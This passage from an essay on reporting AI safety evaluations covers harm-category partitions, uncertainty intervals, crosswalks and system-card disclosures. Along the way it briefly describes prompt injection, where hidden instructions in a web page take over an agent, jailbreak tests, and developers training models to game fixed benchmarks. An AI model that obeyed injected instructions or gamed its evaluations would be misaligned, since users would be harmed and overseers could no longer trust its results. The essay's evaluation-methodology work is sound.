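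If the list of defensible partitions is still too long, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest analysing a random sample of a few thousand. A random sample of 300 can also be informative. If all 300 lead to the same decision, the zero-failure bound implies that no more than about 1% of the list would lead to a different one. Sometimes algebra covers every case at once, as it does for the numbers of fraud and weapons categories.

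A more serious objection is that researchers choose which partitions to list. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three datasets about teenagers. One concluded that digital technology had only a small association with well-being. The other questioned some of the first team's choices, focused on girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association.

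AI tools make it easier both to run many analyses and to select among them. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that AI analysts reached different conclusions from the same data using defensible methods, and that explicit encouragement in their prompts could steer those conclusions substantially. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that researchers could use AI to produce many outcomes and pick the ones they want. Preregistering the list of analyses limits this, provided the list is fair. Testers can make it fairer by asking outside experts to draw it up or by using harm taxonomies published by other organisations.

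Finally, partitions can agree because they share a flaw. If a judge fails to recognise harmful instructions written as poetry, every regrouping of its verdicts will contain the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the 210 benchmarks rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges, and no partition of those results could reveal a failure that appears only in long conversations. Short and colleagues warn that analyses that share influential choices can give a false impression of robustness.

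Testers can address this problem by changing something that all the partitions share. In Zhang's study of judge prompts, the average agreement between rankings was 0.89 with one judge model, but only 0.74 in a second analysis with three judge models. The second analysis did not fully separate the effects of the judge and the wording, but it suggests that the first figure overstated how stable the rankings were. Testers can similarly have a second judge score a sample of the responses, or write new prompts.

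### What AI safety evaluations already use

Most safety benchmarks use few of these methods. Yu and colleagues found that 198 of 210 benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in disclaimers. Some report confidence intervals, and a few repeat their runs or vary their prompts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes current practice in AI evaluation as either giving no measure of uncertainty or running statistics directly on the judges' raw scores. Some studies do correct for multiple comparisons, including Wan and colleagues' comparison of eight evaluators.

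A few evaluations recompute their results under alternative choices, as METR did with its time horizon models. Zhang's study is effectively a small multiverse analysis of judge prompts, and its published rates show why it matters more whether a decision changes across prompts than how widely the rates vary. Suppose a buyer rejects any model with a harmful-response rate above 20%. GPT-4.1 would pass under all 12 prompts, while GLM-5 would pass under eight and fail under four. The buyer could rely on the result for GPT-4.1 but would need better evidence about GLM-5.

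Tools for partial pooling are also available. Mixed-effects models estimate how groups of results deviate from an overall average. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* calls them the standard technique for grouped data and explains their use in defence testing. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply them to AI benchmarks, partly to show how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) combines a prior with a model's results on mathematics tests and advises evaluators to declare a difference between models only when the models' intervals do not overlap.

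Published harm benchmarks do not appear to have tested whether their conclusions would change with a different list of harms. They could often do so without running any model again. For example, MLCommons could sort its AILuminate prompts into the 45 third-level categories of AIR-Bench and see which systems do better or worse when each category counts equally.

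## What a safety report should say about its categories

Readers need the outcome for each prompt to regroup published results in this way, but most see only the report. If the report gives a single refusal rate, they cannot tell whether other categories would have changed the conclusion. A developer can give readers most of what they need in one table and a paragraph of explanation.

### What readers need to know

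| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The categories, where they come from and who chose them | A list based on a company's own policy leaves out harms that the policy does not mention. |
| When the testers fixed the categories | Testers who choose them after seeing the results can pick the ones that favour the model. |
| The unit of counting | A failure rate per message can be much lower than the rate per conversation. |
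| The number of items and failures in each category | Readers can use these counts to calculate the uncertainty and merge categories themselves. |
| The weights behind any overall figure | Different weights can rank the same models differently. |
| Results at two or more levels of detail | An overall rate can hide a weak category, while fine categories alone may be too noisy to compare. |
| The worst category, with its uncertainty | The highest of many rates may be high by chance. |
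| Whether the main conclusion changed under another partition | A result from one partition does not show whether the conclusion depends on it. |

For red teaming, the report should also include the testers' instructions, as Feffer and colleagues recommend.

Many benchmarks make it hard to trace their categories to a source. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 79 explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, external regulations, or societal standards.

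A safety report should explain exactly what it counts, because metrics with the same name can count different things. Solanke found that some attack success rates count every successful attack, while others count repeated uses of one strategy only once. If ten attacks succeed using the same trick, the first method counts ten successes and the second counts one. NESSiE, another benchmark in Solanke's catalogue, counts a success only if the model withholds forbidden information in one case and provides authorised information in a matching case. A model that does each of these 90% of the time could score anywhere from 80% to 90%. Solanke recommends that every benchmark come with a register of its metrics, stating exactly what each one means, who or what judges the responses, and how the results are combined.

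Weights matter most when some requests are much more common than others. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 83% of AIR-Bench's requests for sexual content and 85% of those about violence and extremism. Yu and colleagues multiplied the failure rates by how often each kind of request appears in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They estimated about ten failures on sexual content per 1,000 user queries, and about one on violence and extremism. These are rough estimates because WildChat's users may not be typical, but the gap is far larger than the difference in refusal rates.

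### Rewriting a finding

Suppose a company reports that "the model refused 98% of harmful requests". A version that follows the list might read:

> The company sent 1,000 harmful requests to one fixed version of the model, each as a single message in English. The model refused 980 of them (98%, with a 95% interval of 97% to 99%). The safety team took six categories from the company's usage policy and fixed them before the test. Fraud has 40% of the weight in the overall rate because it has 40% of the requests. With the categories weighted equally, the refusal rate is 96.5%. The model did worst on privacy, where it complied with 6 of 50 requests (12%). After a correction for picking the worst of six categories, the interval for this rate is 3% to 29%. Five of the six failures came from the 25 requests about stalking. The company's limit for the equally weighted average is 5% failures, and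 the model meets it with 3.5%. It also meets the limit if the team merges the categories into three (2.2%) or separates stalking from other privacy requests (4.7%).

| Category | Requests | Failures | Failure rate | Group in the three-way partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 400 | 4 | 1% | Crime and privacy |
| Hacking | 150 | 3 | 2% | Crime and privacy |
| Privacy | 50 | 6 | 12% | Crime and privacy |
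| Hate | 200 | 2 | 1% | Hate and self-harm |
| Self-harm | 100 | 2 | 2% | Hate and self-harm |
| Weapons | 100 | 3 | 3% | Weapons |

With these counts, readers can try partitions that the company did not. If they split stalking into two categories with the same failure rate, the average rises to 6.6%, which is over the limit. The company's conclusion therefore depends on keeping stalking as a single category, which readers could not have discovered from the original sentence.

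The full version is too long for a summary or a press release. A short version could read, "The model refused 98% of 1,000 harmful test requests, but only 88% of the 50 about privacy."

### Keeping results comparable when categories change

Developers sometimes have to change their categories because new risks appear and old tests become too easy. But readers can then mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

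The most direct solution is to run old models on the new test. Suppose last year's model refused 94% of requests on the old test, and this year's refuses 97% on the new one. If last year's model refuses 96% on the new test, only one percentage point of the apparent three-point improvement comes from the model. If the developer changed only the grouping and kept the result for each prompt, it can regroup the old results without running the old model again.

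Rerunning old models on a new test can mislead if testers built the test from those models' failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes prompts designed to jailbreak OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI points out that those models' lower refusal rates on these prompts are therefore expected. The effect can be large. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of harmful prompts, independently. On a test made only of prompts that the first model failed, that model would fail almost every time and the second about 10% of the time, although they are equally safe.

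A *crosswalk* is a table that shows where the items in each old category went. Suppose a developer creates a new category for extremism, using prompts from two old ones:

| Old category | Prompts | Failures last year | Prompts that stay | Prompts that move to extremism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 200 | 10 (5%) | 150 | 50 |
| Hate | 100 | 1 (1%) | 80 | 20 |

If the developer kept only the category totals, it can estimate last year's failure rate for extremism by assuming that each old category's failures were spread evenly across its prompts. This gives (50 × 5% + 20 × 1%) / 70, or about 3.9%. But the extremism prompts could have produced none of the 11 failures or all of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 16%. A crosswalk is much more useful if the developer also keeps the result for each prompt.

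Developers can also publish results from both the old and new tests for a while, so that the two series overlap. OpenAI did something similar after it updated some of its alignment evaluations in late September, adding GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to the card as an appendix.

Running one model on both tests can reveal a jump in scores between them, but it can't show whether other models' scores would change by the same amount. When METR changed its task suite, older models' time horizons fell while newer models' rose, so no single conversion factor could have linked the two series.

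### When old models are no longer available

A developer that has stored an old model's responses can regroup them, or have a new judge grade them, without access to the model. The comparison then has to use only the prompts that both tests share. If the developer did not keep the responses, it can run the old test on its new models for one or two more releases. This also gives the old and new models results on the same test, although it adds little if the new models already get nearly perfect scores on it.

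Open models make useful fixed reference points because anyone can keep a copy of their weights. AILuminate already grades systems against two such models. If none of these options is possible, the developer should mark a break and start a new series. Charts should not join the old and new results with a line, because that would imply a comparison nobody has made.

Even a model that is still available may have changed. OpenAI's comparison figures for older models can come from later versions of those models, so they may differ from the figures at launch. If a later version is safer, the comparison will understate the improvement since launch. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the date of access, the settings and a checksum of the model's weights (a short code that changes if the weights do).

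### What OpenAI's system card discloses

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers much of the list. It reports results by safety category, with separate tests for users under 18 in six categories: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The standards for these tests come from OpenAI's own safety policies. OpenAI explains that it built its main set of test conversations around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A table of jailbreak results for biological, violent and cybersecurity risks includes 95% intervals.

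OpenAI reports that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all safety evaluations. If this is true in every category, Astra is at least as safe overall, however the categories are weighted. In the image tests, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hate, but OpenAI notes that the difference is not statistically significant. A small test could miss a real decline, so such a claim needs confidence intervals. If a model's safe responses fell from 96 out of 100 to 93 out of 100, the difference would not be significant, but the data would be consistent with a true fall of as much as nine points.

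OpenAI uses different units of counting within the card and states them. In the multi-turn jailbreak tests, an attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists them all. A model that resisted each attempt 99% of the time would pass only 37% of tests with 100 independent attempts. For prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a web page or document try to take over an AI agent, OpenAI reports the model's average success rate per query. This rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If an agent faced 100 independent attacks at these rates, the chance that at least one would succeed would fall from 98% to 19%. Both ways of reporting the result are accurate, but the per-query rate makes the agent seem much safer.

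The Astra card's categories only partly match those of earlier cards. OpenAI used the same type of challenging conversations in its card for GPT-5.6, but called the section "disallowed content" rather than "safe completions". The tests for users under 18 first appeared in OpenAI's August update to that card. The Astra card also drops two older prompt injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones. Mowshowitz had already complained in *GPT-5.6*, a review of the previous card, that changes in method made many of that card's measurements incompatible with older ones.

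Headings changed again within weeks. In September, OpenAI had a test called "Coding Deception". In the corresponding place, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, both have a test called "Blocker Deception". Readers can't tell from the headings whether the test changed or only its name, but they could with a crosswalk.

### What Anthropic's system cards disclose

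Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of the same model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A refusal rate for one configuration may therefore be wrong for the other, so a report should label each result with its configuration as well as its category.

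Such labels are easy to get wrong. Anthropic published the previous card, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Two days later, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and recorded the change in a public log.

Both cards group Anthropic's standard safety evaluations into usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity, so the broad categories match. The September results were mixed compared with Mythos 5's, so any claim about which model is safer overall depends on how one weights the results. The June card lists suicide and self-harm as an area where results got worse, a decline that a single score for user wellbeing could have hidden.

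### What the benchmark checklist asks for

Yu and colleagues' review includes a checklist of 37 items for people who design safety benchmarks. It covers some of what readers need to know about categories:

| Disclosure | What the checklist asks for |
|---|---|
| Categories and who chose them | The types of risk, those left out, and whose values determine what counts as harm |
| When the testers fixed the categories | Versions of the judge, scoring rules and annotation guidelines, but no date for the categories |
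| Unit of counting | How the benchmark measures each risk |
| Items and failures per category | Nothing specific |
| Weights | A comparison with how common each harm is in real use, but not the weights behind an overall score |
| Results at two levels | Nothing specific |
| Worst category with its uncertainty | Intervals or worst-case bounds for the main metrics only |
| Another partition | Tests with other random seeds, prompt wordings and judge versions, but not other categories |

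Because the checklist requires intervals only for "main metrics", a benchmark could satisfy it and still leave out the intervals readers most need, which are those for fine categories with few prompts. When Yu and colleagues applied the checklist to AIR-Bench, they criticised the benchmark for reporting an 89% refusal rate without an interval. With 5,694 independent prompts, that interval would be only about one percentage point either way. In a fine category with 18 prompts, 16 refusals would also give a rate of 89%, but the interval would run from about 65% to 99%.

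Designers following the checklist also compare their coverage with that of earlier benchmarks and explain how they will add new risks. These are useful steps towards a crosswalk, but they do not show readers how to convert old results into new categories.

### The costs of disclosure

A detailed table can show attackers where a model is weak, for example by reporting that the model complies with 30% of requests about one step in making a poison. The developer can give outside evaluators the full table and merge that step with related ones in the public version until it has fixed the problem. In the public version, the developer should state that it has withheld detail, who has seen that detail, and whether it changes the main conclusion.

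SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows the value of giving evaluators more access. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested several variants of OpenAI's model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. An early variant, with only its separate biological filters turned off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout, so testing only those would have missed the problem.

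OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the model's public release. It published its summary about two weeks after the release, so the public learned about the weakness only after OpenAI had addressed it.

For less dangerous categories, a developer can publish a file with one row per prompt that gives an identifier, the category labels and the outcome, but not the prompt itself. Readers could then regroup the results without receiving a collection of harmful requests. They would have to trust the labels, so an evaluator with access to the prompts should check a sample of them.

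Readers are also more likely to draw conclusions from noise when categories are small. A developer can reduce this risk by writing "2 of 18" instead of "11%", showing uncertainty intervals, and not ranking models by categories with so few trials. Leaving out small categories would be worse, because some of them, such as nerve gas, cover severe harms.

The third drawback is that when a regulator or industry body requires particular categories, developers may train their models to do well on those and neglect the rest. Yu and colleagues warn that fixed metrics encourage this kind of gaming, and 186 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed use predefined, fixed data. A reasonable compromise is a small set of required categories for comparing companies, along with categories and prompts that evaluators keep private and change regularly.

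OpenAI applies a similar idea to attacks. For half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests, it used an attacking model that had not generated any of its training data. An evaluator could likewise compare a model's refusal rates on public and private categories. A rate of 99% on the public categories and 90% on the private ones would suggest that the developer had trained for the test, but the private prompts might also be harder. Running both sets on a model that predates the public categories would help separate the two explanations.
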